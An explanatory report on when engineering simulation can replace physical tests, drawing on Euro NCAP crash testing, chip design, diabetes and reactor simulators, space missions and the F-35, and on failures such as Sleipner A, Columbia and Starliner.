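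A less obvious problem was that the simulated seat belt lay across the small woman's chest in a position that technicians could not reproduce, because the dummy's breasts pushed the real belt outwards. In the same car, simulation and test differed most on the risk of head injury to a small woman driving at 56 km/h, which is one of the cases Euro NCAP now scores on simulation alone. The two cases it checks on a sled have a mid-sized man and a large man in the driver's seat, so they might not expose an error of this kind.

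Makers may also predict the results of the full-scale crashes, but Euro NCAP is much stricter about these predictions. In the offset crash, the predicted chest compression of the small female dummy must be within about 1.3 millimetres of the measurement. If it is, Euro NCAP uses the predicted value, which avoids arguments about random variation between tests. Otherwise, it uses the measured value. A maker therefore gains little from an optimistic prediction of a full-scale crash, but could gain much more from an optimistic simulation of a frontal variation that nobody tests.

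### Cars designed for the test

Physical tests can also mislead if carmakers know the exact test conditions in advance. Michiel van Ratingen, the head of Euro NCAP, told reporters that for thirty years the organization had mostly tested crashes at one speed and one overlap. A carmaker that wants five stars will optimize the car for those conditions. Smy's article *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* quotes van Ratingen as saying, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations".

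Simulation can also help correct a physical test, as it does with the side-impact dummy. If the dummy's arm lines up with its top rib, the arm can push that rib in by about 40 millimetres instead of 20, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from 0% to 50%. Ellway and colleagues report that carmakers have responded with measures that lift the arm clear of the rib. This improves the score but may not protect a person, whose ribs and shoulders are shaped differently. Euro NCAP may now assess that rib differently if the carmaker uses simulation to show how much of the load comes from the arm and that a human body would not face the same risk.

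Euro NCAP's broader answer is to define a range of conditions and test anywhere within it. European law already allows this where a rule gives a range of values for a test. The test service may choose any value in the range during approval, and inspectors who later check cars from the production line must choose one at random. For its 2029 side-impact tests, Euro NCAP is considering choosing at random which side to hit, and changing the point of impact and the seat positions.

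Euro NCAP uses simulation most in testing systems that prevent crashes, such as automatic braking. Each type of scenario has a grid of conditions. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, for example, the conditions vary by speed and by where along the car's width the pedestrian would be hit. The carmaker predicts the result for each cell and may use simulation to do so. Euro NCAP then picks cells at random and tests them on a track. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) requires at least 75% of the track tests in each group of scenarios to agree with the simulations. Otherwise, Euro NCAP rejects the carmaker's simulations for that group. The provisional criteria for agreement include an impact speed within 1 metre per second of the simulated one.

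The protection this gives depends on the number of track tests. Suppose Euro NCAP tests eight cells and requires the results in at least six to agree with the model's predictions. A model right in 90% of cells would pass about 96% of the time, but a model right in 60% would still pass about 32% of the time. With twenty tests and at least fifteen required to agree, the weaker model's chance of passing would fall to about 13%.

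The track tests also check whether the car's sensors detect objects, which the simulations may leave out. Makers may assume "perfect perception", meaning the simulated sensors detect every object in their field of view. Such a simulation can show whether the car brakes in time once it has recognized a pedestrian, but not whether it will recognize one. Simulating more cells cannot correct this model-form error, but a track test with a real camera might expose it, at least in the light and weather of the test.

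Testing within a range should make simulation more useful to carmakers, because they cannot afford to crash a car at every speed and angle that Euro NCAP might choose. Euro NCAP can use a few physical tests to check a large set of predictions. But this only works if any simulated case can also be tested physically, which may soon no longer be true. From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to score simulations that replace dummies with detailed models of the human body, including one of an average-sized woman, for whom no suitable dummy for frontal crashes exists. Researchers can compare these body models with experiments on cadavers, and carmakers can still check their car models in sled tests with dummies, but nobody will be able to crash a car with a living person in it to check what the two models predict together.

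## In which other fields has simulation taken the place of tests?

Chip designers, makers of insulin systems, reactor vendors, spacecraft engineers and the US military have all used simulation where a test would have been too slow, too dangerous or impossible. Some replaced far more testing than others, but all of them kept testing something physical.

| Field | What simulation replaced | What engineers still tested | Degree |
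|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Trial manufacture during design | Finished chips | Fewer prototypes |
| Automated insulin systems | Animal trials | The system in human patients | One test replaced |
| Power reactors | A large accident in a real plant | Scaled facilities, fuel and components | No full test |
| Mars landers and the Webb telescope | A rehearsal of the whole mission | Materials, parts and large assemblies | No full test |
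| F-35 fighter | 64 combat trials against modern defences | Open-air missions and weapons | One test replaced |

### Computer chips

A modern chip can contain billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. Making a trial version takes months and requires an expensive set of masks, the stencils for the circuit's pattern. Nobody can rewire the finished chip if it has a fault. Designers therefore simulate the chip extensively before anyone makes it, and finish with a set of checks called sign-off.

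This works because the factory has already measured the parts. When chips had only hundreds of transistors, chipmakers modelled each one from basic physics, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit*. That became impractical as chips grew. In 1987, the Taiwanese company TSMC opened as a factory that made chips only for other firms, and designers then also needed a way to know what another company's production line could do.

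The factory's solution was the process design kit, a set of files for one manufacturing process. It contains models of standard transistors, based on the factory's own measurements, and rules about which shapes the production line can make reliably. Shaji (2026), in *Understanding the PDK Generation Process*, also lists data on the wiring and on ready-made memory and logic cells, which are small groups of transistors that each do a simple job. A circuit simulator therefore only has to calculate how parts with known behaviour act together.

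The kit also keeps designers inside the validated domain, because software rejects any layout that breaks the factory's rules. It is as if the maker of the shelf bracket could use only tested arms and joints from a catalogue. Designers of microscopic machines, such as tiny motion sensors, have no equivalent catalogue because they compete by inventing new shapes, and no factory can measure every shape in advance. Most designers of chips that work with light were also still calculating from basic physics when Semiconductor Engineering described the problem.

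Simulation is less dependable for designs the catalogue doesn't cover, such as the stacks of chips that manufacturers increasingly put in one package. The layers heat up, expand by different amounts and warp. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Simulation Closes Gap Between Chip Design Optimization And Manufacturability*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne says engineers can't trust a simulation until they have "correlated it to enough real-world test data".

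Even with good models of the parts, the first version of a chip rarely works well enough to sell. Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, found in its regular industry survey that for about twenty years, some 30% of projects went into production without a revised version, and that 24% did in 2022. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) puts the figure at 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024.

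The long decline is less certain than it appears. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports a change in how participants were recruited in 2024, so earlier figures are not directly comparable with later ones. The fall since 2024 is better evidence. Siemens EDA reports that the latest survey included 320 people working on this kind of chip. With a random sample of that size, a result of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But processors and AI accelerators were strongly represented, and a sample with more of the hardest projects would show a lower success rate even if no type of project had become less successful.

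Errors in a chip's logic remain a major cause of revised versions, while faulty transistor models don't seem to be the main problem. Often the chip does exactly what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. The industry calls the search for such errors "functional verification", where "verification" doesn't have its other meaning of checking that a program solves its equations. Simulation can find an error only if someone simulates a case that triggers it. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. Designers can instead prove some properties mathematically, but only those that someone thought to state.

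Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail when hardware, software and power management interact in real use, although each block passed every check. The survey does not establish why success has fallen, but it does show that designers still depend on physical chips to discover faults, even though simulation has replaced most trial versions. The design company does not need a regulator's approval. It decides when it trusts the simulation enough to pay for manufacturing, and it bears the cost if it is wrong.

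### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to supply it themselves. An "artificial pancreas" delivers insulin automatically. A sensor measures sugar under the skin, and an algorithm calculates how much insulin a pump should release. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so developers used to test their algorithms on animals before people.

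In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator as a substitute for those animal trials. Three months later the agency allowed a human trial of an algorithm that its developers had tested only on the simulator. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues built the simulator at the universities of Virginia and Padua, and *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009) describes how it works. The University of Virginia said that skipping the animal trials had cut development from several years to six months.

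The simulator's equations describe how sugar moves from the stomach into the blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from the pump to the places where it acts. The equations have 26 adjustable numbers, such as how strongly the body responds to insulin, and each set of 26 makes one virtual patient. The 300 virtual patients are divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Separate models add the errors of commercial sensors and the delays of commercial pumps. According to *Diabetes Technology*, simulating one patient for a day takes less than two seconds, so testing an algorithm on all 300 for a simulated day takes about ten minutes.

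Kovatchev and colleagues found that the virtual patients reproduced the range of insulin responses in real patients, the blood-sugar records of children in a clinical study, and the results of experiments in which doctors moderately lowered adults' blood sugar.

The evidence had larger gaps than this list suggests. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that when the team built the simulator, it had reliable data on how the 26 numbers vary together only for adults without diabetes. The team assumed that the numbers vary in the same way in people with diabetes and changed some of the averages, then changed them again to represent adolescents and children. The 2008 version also described low blood sugar poorly, although that is the most immediate danger from an automated pump. The team corrected this in 2013, using data from 32 patients.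 Both versions were validated only for a single meal, because the virtual patients' response to insulin, unlike a real person's, does not change during the day.

The FDA's decision was still reasonable, because the simulator only had to justify a closely supervised trial. Animals are also imperfect models of human patients, and Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients can expose an algorithm's limits better than a small group of animals, though they insist that simulation cannot replace clinical trials. In the first international trial, 20 adults spent one night in hospital using the automated system and another managing their insulin in the usual way. They had 5 episodes of low blood sugar overnight with the system and 23 without it. Thirty-two academic research groups had used the simulator by 2014.

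### The FDA's current guidance

The FDA has a general nine-step procedure for deciding whether to trust a simulation of a medical device. It issued the final guidance in November 2023, and FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the steps in the agency's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024).

A manufacturer begins with a precise question about the real world, such as whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected loads. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then states what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. It also rates the risk of relying on the model, using the same method as the ASME standard on which the guidance builds.

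The manufacturer next plans how to show that the model is credible, with more rigour when the risk is greater. A laboratory validation, for example, could use anything from one specimen to a statistically meaningful sample. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show it the plan before carrying it out, much as EASA agrees test cases for antenna housings in advance. Under the guidance, manufacturers can also present a good calibration as evidence, though often only to complement validation against independent data.

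The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes those based purely on machine learning. If a product combines the two, the guidance covers only the part based on physics or physiology. So a company that wants to replace a test with a neural network trained on measurements can't rely on this procedure.

A procedure also can't supply missing measurements. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* acknowledges that many existing models haven't been rigorously evaluated, and that good data from living people are scarce. Data were easier to get for the diabetes simulator because doctors can measure blood sugar cheaply and often.

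### Accidents in power reactors

Reactor designers have to show that a plant would survive accidents that nobody would stage in a real plant. In the classic case, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and emergency systems have to deliver water before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat. US regulations require calculations showing that the tubes stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), among other limits.

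Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted either a calculation based on pessimistic assumptions that it prescribes or a realistic simulation with an estimate of its uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, engineers commonly run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. If 59 random runs all stay below the limit, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the simulated outcomes would too, since 3/59 is about 5%. As with the ten thousand simulated brackets, this covers only the uncertainties that engineers put into the simulation.

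Engineers need experiments to check the equations they use to simulate nuclear reactor accidents. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, they repeatedly subjected a small nuclear reactor to loss-of-coolant accidents between 1978 and 1985. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, while a large commercial reactor produces more than 3,000. Most other test facilities use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

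A small facility can't reproduce a large plant in every respect. If engineers halve every dimension, the volume falls to an eighth but the surface area only to a quarter, so the model has twice as much surface for each litre of water and loses heat too quickly. They therefore build several facilities that each preserve a different feature of the plant. One might keep the plant's full height, so that gravity drives the water realistically, but be much narrower. A simulation that matches experiments at several scales is more likely to be right about the full-size plant, though applying it there is still an extrapolation.

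The American company NuScale recently took a new design through this process. Its small reactor circulates cooling water without pumps, because the water rises as it heats and sinks as it cools. NuScale validated its accident simulations partly with an electrically heated model, about one third of full scale, at Oregon State University. During the review, the NRC's independent advisers worried that in some accidents, condensed steam could dilute the boron in the water. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction from restarting. NuScale added holes to an internal structure so the water would mix better.

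The NRC certified NuScale's reactor design in January 2023, but its rule left three matters open, including whether the steam generator tubes would survive surges of water and steam inside them. The NRC had not accepted NuScale's method for calculating those surges, so anyone wanting to build the reactor would have had to settle the question first. The NRC accepted the simulations for most purposes and withheld approval where the evidence was too weak. In May 2025 it approved a more powerful version of the reactor.

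NuScale had no plant in operation at that point, so the approval shows what persuaded a regulator, but operating experience has yet to show whether the calculations are right. Older plants provide only a little evidence, because no commercial pressurized-water reactor, the common type, has had the large pipe break that analysts studied most. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a much smaller leak through a valve that stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Correct calculations of a large break would not have prevented the accident, and researchers paid far more attention to small leaks afterwards.

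### Landing on Mars

NASA can't rehearse a Mars landing on Earth, because the Martian atmosphere is only about 1% as dense as Earth's and gravity is 38% as strong. The Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, also used a new landing method, in which a heat shield and a parachute slowed the spacecraft before a rocket-powered platform lowered the rover to the ground on cables. Engineers simulated the whole descent thousands of times with different winds, air densities and equipment errors, and tested the pieces separately.

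Some of those tests changed the design. In 2007 engineers exposed samples of the planned heat shield to a jet of extremely hot gas, and the material failed under conditions like those expected during entry, so NASA switched to a different one. Engineers also opened the parachute in a huge wind tunnel in California and flew the landing radar over the desert on a helicopter and a jet. Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target area.

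The wind tunnel could show that Curiosity's parachute was strong, but only at speeds far below the speed of sound. NASA relied largely on high-altitude tests of similar parachutes in 1972 to predict how it would behave at supersonic speed. The parachute worked, but one successful landing did not show how much margin it had, and later tests cast doubt on NASA's reasoning. In 2014 and 2015, two much larger experimental parachutes tore apart at supersonic speed high above the Pacific. Engineers concluded that opening at supersonic speed might strain the fabric in ways that slower tests did not reveal. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, NASA used rockets to test its parachute three times in thin air at supersonic speed.

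### The James Webb Space Telescope

The Webb telescope was too large to test whole in its operating conditions. Its mirror is 6.5 metres across, and its five-layer sunshield is about the size of a tennis court. It launched folded up in December 2021 and operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut can repair it. The mirror and instruments must stay at around −230°C while the other side of the sunshield faces the Sun.

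In 2017, engineers put the James Webb Space Telescope's mirror and instruments in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston for about three months and cooled them to their working temperature. The open sunshield was too big for the chamber, so engineers unfolded it in an ordinary clean room, measured how well a one-third-scale model blocked heat, and used simulation to predict the temperatures of the complete telescope. They also had to calculate the mirror's shape in space, because on Earth it sags under its own weight. Shaking and noise tests of the assembled parts were still useful for finding simpler faults, such as the screws that engineers found had come off the sunshield's cover in 2018.

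Part-by-part testing can miss faults that arise only when the parts work together, as happened with Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019. NASA reduced that danger for Webb's optics by including small motors that can move each of the mirror's 18 segments. The simulation therefore only had to show that any error in the mirror's final shape would be small enough for the motors to correct.

Webb unfolded successfully, and its images were sharper than NASA had required. But in May 2022 a tiny meteoroid damaged a mirror segment more than NASA's models had suggested a single impact would. Nobody had been able to test the mirror in that environment beforehand. The motors could correct only part of the damage, and NASA has since limited how long the telescope points in the direction where such impacts are most energetic.

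### The F-35's simulated battles

The US military's test ranges lacked the modern air defences it wanted to test its F-35 fighter against. It planned to fly most of the operational evaluation in the open air and run 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator in Maryland where pilots fly against models of enemy aircraft and missiles. This fits Title 10, which doesn't allow operational testing to rely on simulation alone.

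The simulator took about eight years. The programme started it in 2015, after abandoning one that the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was building. Formal operational testing began in December 2018. A year later the Pentagon's test office reported that the simulator team had fallen significantly behind its earlier schedules but was making good progress. When the open-air trials ended in June 2021, validation of the simulator was still unfinished. The office could give no date for the remaining 64 trials.

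The military finally accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed all 64 trials that month. According to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the simulator still had 65 shortcomings against its requirements, including some in its models of the F-35 and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the measures for dealing with these shortcomings and judged the trials would be adequate.

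The delay undermined the purpose of testing before full production. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (GAO, April 2022), by the auditors of the US Congress, reported that approval for full-rate production was more than ten years late, largely because of the simulator. The simulator can't account for the whole delay, because operational testing started only in 2018. But the military kept buying aircraft while it waited. In May 2023 the programme was making more than 125 a year, according to the GAO. At that rate, it would have built about 280 between the end of the open-air trials and the end of the simulated ones. If the simulated trials had revealed a serious fault, the military would have had to modify all of those aircraft.

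Full-rate production officially began in March 2024, a month after DOT&E finished its evaluation. The evaluation report is classified, so the public can't tell how well the simulator matched the open-air flights or what the trials found. The threat models are probably the hardest part to validate, because the United States can't arrange for an adversary to fire its missiles over an instrumented range.

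The work also delayed tests of the next upgrade, Block 4. DOT&E wanted the simulator to include the aircraft's new software and weapons, but the team had spent its time validating the older version, so the simulator was already out of date when it was ready. A simulation of a product that keeps changing needs to be validated repeatedly.

### What the successes have in common

In the four fields outside the military, engineers mostly used simulation to combine separate measurements. Chipmakers measure transistors, doctors had measured how people absorb sugar and insulin, and reactor and spacecraft engineers tested parts and scaled models. The simulations did worst where such measurements were missing, as with stacked chips, very low blood sugar and the meteoroid that hit the Webb telescope.

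The successful users also didn't need a complete prediction. The diabetes simulator only had to show that an algorithm was safe enough to try under supervision, and Webb's engineers only had to show that the mirror's motors could correct any misalignment. In both cases someone could fix an error later, just as a chip company can revise a chip. Reactor designers can't count on fixing errors later, so they need wide safety margins and a regulator willing to withhold approval, as the NRC did over NuScale's steam generators.

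The F-35 differs most clearly from chips and insulin systems in cost. The 64 trials took less than a month, but their simulator took eight years and initially served one version of one aircraft. A chip factory measures its transistors once for each manufacturing process, and many customers then use the results to design many chips. Dozens of research groups shared the diabetes simulator. Validation is expensive in all these fields, and it saves the most time where engineers can use the same measurements for many designs.

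## When has reliance on simulation failed?

Sharing a simulation between designs saves time, but it can copy a mistake from one design to the next. After the concrete base of an offshore platform sank in 1991, Norwegian engineers found the same error in the base of another platform. Misplaced reliance on simulation also contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and it cut short the first flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019. In 2010 a Formula One team that had designed its car without a wind tunnel finished last, though simulation was probably not the main reason.

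### The Sleipner A platform

The Sleipner A gas platform was to stand on the floor of the North Sea on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for attaching the deck when about 1,000 tonnes of water a minute began pouring in. The base sank 18 minutes later, but all 22 people on board escaped (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum). *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

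The base was a cluster of 24 large cells. Where the straight walls between cells met, they enclosed small triangular spaces that were open at the top and filled with water. The water pushed on the walls of these spaces, and one wall broke.

To calculate the forces, the designers had divided the base into 23,000 pieces for finite element analysis. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), Statoil, which operated the gas field, later found that the calculated shear forces (those that tend to slide one part of the wall past the next) were only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed.

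A hand calculation quickly gives the right value. The water pushes evenly on the wall and the two ends hold it in place, so each end carries half the load. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, revisited the problem in *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) using a wall 5 metres across. Under 65 metres of water, each end of such a wall carries about 160 tonnes per metre of height. An engineer who had done this calculation would have noticed that the computer gave little more than half that load.

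The re-analysis also shows how a program can get such a simple number wrong. Finite element programs usually make neighbouring pieces fit together exactly but balance the forces on them only approximately. When NAFEMS used large pieces and added up the stresses on one side of the critical section, the shear force came out in the wrong direction. Much smaller pieces still left a spread of about 20%. The forces at the corners of the pieces, from the same calculation, gave the correct shear. The error was therefore in setting up the model and reading its results. Repeating the calculation with smaller pieces, the check that Schwer suspected engineers most often skip, should have raised doubts.

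The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues report that, under the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, the wall should have failed at the water pressure found at a depth of 120 metres, but it broke at about 65. It had to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with a safety factor of 1.5. Either error alone would probably have made the wall seem strong enough. Even with the correct forces, the code apparently still gave a failure depth of 120 metres. With the correct strength but only 53% of the force, the wall would have seemed safe down to 65/0.53, or about 123 metres.

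A hand calculation of the forces might therefore not have saved the platform by itself. It would have helped, because engineers manually checked the places that the software marked as critical, which did not include the ends of this wall. A physical test of the joint could have caught both errors, and it would surely have cost far less than the $700 million loss. Norwegian Contractors tested eight full-scale sections after the accident and confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

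Better simulation could have caught the problem too. Collins and Vecchio, working for the design firm after the accident, used software based on years of experiments with reinforced concrete. Its first run predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew the actual figure, but a first run within 5% of it suggests the physics was not too difficult to simulate.

The designers had some reason to trust their software, which engineers had developed for earlier platforms of the same type. It let them check several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads, and they trusted it enough to specify outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. They couldn't simply thicken the walls to be safe, because a base that was too heavy would not float. Their formal quality checks also missed the errors.

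The same consultant had made the same mistake on the base of Draugen, a platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. Shell stopped work for about three months while it obtained independent analyses. Engineers designed the new Sleipner base using the hand methods of twenty years earlier, and finished before corrected computer results were available. Gas production began in August 1993.

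### Columbia and the foam

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had about two weeks to judge whether it could return safely, and they concluded that it could. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

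To assess the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, Boeing engineers used Crater, a formula that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had calibrated it with small pieces of foam, ice and metal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report of August 2003, compared the range of those tests with the values used for Columbia. In metric units they were:

| Quantity | Crater's validated range | Columbia's foam, as analysed |
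|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 49 cubic centimetres | About 20,000 cubic centimetres |
| Diameter | 1 to 5 centimetres | 15 centimetres |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 16 to 48 kilograms per cubic metre | 38 kilograms per cubic metre |
| Speed | Up to 247 metres per second | About 213 metres per second |

The foam's density, proportions and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest piece tested. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because engineers did not believe any could hit the shuttle.

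Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile's full thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had shown that Crater overestimated damage only for small debris, so the engineers had little basis for assuming the same for a block 400 times larger.

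They were right about the tiles. When investigators fired foam at tiles that May, at up to 252 metres per second, it left only small craters and streaks, according to The Washington Times (2003). The fatal mistake was about the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels.

The engineers had a similar formula for these panels, calibrated with small cylinders of ice. It indicated that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the foam's possible paths led to the panels, at an angle of 21 degrees. The analysts judged that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice, but they had no measurements of foam hitting a panel. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

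Investigators made that measurement in July 2003, when they fired a 0.76-kilogram block of foam at a panel at 237 metres per second. The foam punched a hole about 40 centimetres square, and Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the damage surprised the testers.

NASA could have run this test years before the accident. During the flight, it could hardly have arranged one, but it could have tried to get pictures of the wing. Engineers and a manager made three requests for images of the shuttle, and senior managers declined to pursue them. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. The analysts never fully explained their assumptions and uncertainties to the managers.

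Past success had also made foam seem less dangerous than it was. After an earlier strike, NASA justified further flights partly on the grounds that foam had never done damage that threatened a shuttle's safety in 112 flights. By the 3/n rule, 112 flights without such damage show only that the chance per flight is below about 2.7%, or one in 37. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's mission, called NASA's justification "lousy" in an email during the flight, but she worried mainly about whether the next shuttle could launch on time.

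The board found another untested extrapolation in the shuttle's bolt catchers, which were meant to catch fragments when the booster rockets separated. NASA had certified them by extending an analysis of similar but not identical devices, without testing the ones that flew. The few bolt catchers the board tested fell short, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now.

### Starliner's missing half hour

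Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and first launched it on 20 December 2019, without a crew. The capsule copied the time from its Atlas V rocket too early in the countdown, which left its clock 11 hours off, SpaceNews reports. It therefore missed the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. By the time controllers had corrected the problem, the capsule had burned too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed two days later.

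Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together, but they ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the engine firing due about half an hour after lift-off. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, says in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error.

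After the missed firing, engineers checked the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit and found a second error. The capsule discards its service module before re-entry. After separation, the module needs a different map of its thrusters and valves, which Boeing had left out. The module could have fired the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule, perhaps damaging its heat shield. Controllers sent up a correction about three hours before landing.

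Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator, a program that imitated the module's propulsion controller, while the real controller was in New Mexico for an engine test. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the test could not reveal the omission. During the flight, engineers repeated the sequence with the real controller, which was back in the laboratory, and found the error.

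Both faults arose at the connections between parts that had each passed their own tests. Mulholland said that engineers had thought it more logical to test the mission in "chunks", because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Such a run costs little compared with a space flight. According to SciTechDaily, Boeing later ran a full rehearsal that began 26 hours before the simulated launch and continued through docking and landing. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that the investigation made 80 recommendations, including end-to-end tests with as much flight hardware as possible.

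Starliner also had thruster problems, which longer software tests did not solve. Some thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and five failed in June 2024 as the capsule approached the station with two astronauts on board. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving it.

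After the 2024 Starliner thruster failures, engineers fired a thruster on the ground in the pattern planned for the return flight. They then used longer and more frequent pulses to match the heat in orbit more closely, and reproduced the loss of thrust, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024). Physical tests also cover a limited range of conditions, so a thruster that passes at one temperature may fail at a higher one. In September 2026 NASA planned another uncrewed flight for as early as December, partly to check Boeing's changes to keep the thrusters cooler, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026).

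### A racing car without a wind tunnel

Formula One teams normally develop a car's shape with both CFD and a wind tunnel, but for the 2010 season the new Virgin Racing team used only CFD. Its designer, Nick Wirth, had worked on an American sports car developed with both methods. In Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?*, Wirth said the sports car had performed better on the track than the wind tunnel predicted, and called the experience a turning point.

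Virgin finished last in the 2010 championship. Its car had too small a fuel tank to finish races at full power and had to be redesigned mid-season. In the first six races of 2011, the team never started higher than the tenth row, according to AIwire's *Virgin's CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011). Motorsport Week's *Virgin gives up on all-CFD approach to F1* (2011) reports that the team parted with Wirth that June and stopped relying on CFD alone.

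These results do not show that the CFD was wrong. The small fuel tank was not an aerodynamic error, and the team does not seem to have published a comparison of predicted and measured airflow. The CFD may have had model-form error in the flow around the wheels or under the car, but a poor design whose airflow the CFD predicted correctly could also have produced slow lap times.

Money clearly influenced the choice of method. Virgin had planned its budget for a spending cap that never came into force. Its team principal, John Booth, said in *Virgin to rely on CFD again* (2010) that one upgrade would have cost six or eight times as much to develop conventionally. Symscape's *Is CFD Flawed?* argues that the realistic alternative was to spend everything on a wind tunnel and have nothing left for racing. But Symscape sells CFD software, so it had an interest in blaming the budget. A team can also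 rent a tunnel instead of building one.

Inexperience mattered too. Wirth's company had doubled its staff to 110 engineers in about six months, according to Pitpass' *Wirth Research breaks new ground in design of Virgin F1 car* (2009). In Pitpass' *CFD Clearly It Wasnt Wirth It*, team driver Timo Glock calls Wirth and his crew "not that experienced compared with the other guys".

Two other new teams joined Formula One in 2010, and neither scored a point, even though only Virgin relied solely on CFD. Virgin's successor, Marussia, did not score until 2014, three years after the team stopped relying solely on CFD. So a small budget and a new organization probably explain most of the poor results. A wind tunnel might have made the car faster, but probably not enough to make the team competitive.

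### Five kinds of failure

The failures described so far fall into five kinds, each of which calls for a different check.

| Kind of failure | Example | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model set-up | Forces in Sleipner A's wall | A hand calculation or a finer division into pieces |
| Missing physics | The failed ignition forecasts of 2012 | Measurements close to the intended conditions |
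| Use beyond the validated domain | Crater applied to Columbia's foam | Comparing every input with the tested range, then testing outside it |
| Interactions between parts | Starliner's clock and thruster map | A continuous run with the real hardware |
| Organisational misuse | NASA's handling of the doubts about Columbia | Reviewers who can demand a measurement |

A serious accident often takes more than one kind of failure. On Sleipner A, a faulty strength formula would have hidden the danger even if the calculated forces had been correct. On Columbia, the engineers used a model outside the range where it had been validated, and then the organization failed to act on their doubts. Virgin's car is hard to classify without the team's measurements.

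When a simulation gives a wrong answer, organisational misuse usually explains why nobody caught it, but seldom how it arose. Statoil's investigators found that the designers had made few independent evaluations of the computer's results. According to Aerospace America, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said in 2026 that investigations of Starliner's earlier flights had often stopped before reaching the real cause of a problem. A more detailed simulation does not help much if nobody is responsible for questioning its results.

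The right check is also easier to identify after an accident. Any one wall of Sleipner A was easy to calculate by hand, but the designers had thousands of places to consider. The most useful checks are therefore those that take little effort and can expose many different errors. For example, a program can warn its user when an input is outside the validated range, and a full rehearsal can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

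### Why these cases give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often reliance on simulation fails, because accident reports don't show how many times people trusted a simulation in place of a test. Four failures would be a rate of 4% if there were 100 such decisions, and 0.004% if there were 100,000.

Governments and companies investigate accidents that kill people or cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company whose simulation worked has little reason to publish the details, and may want to keep them from competitors. Counting only the published failures therefore makes simulation look less reliable than it is.

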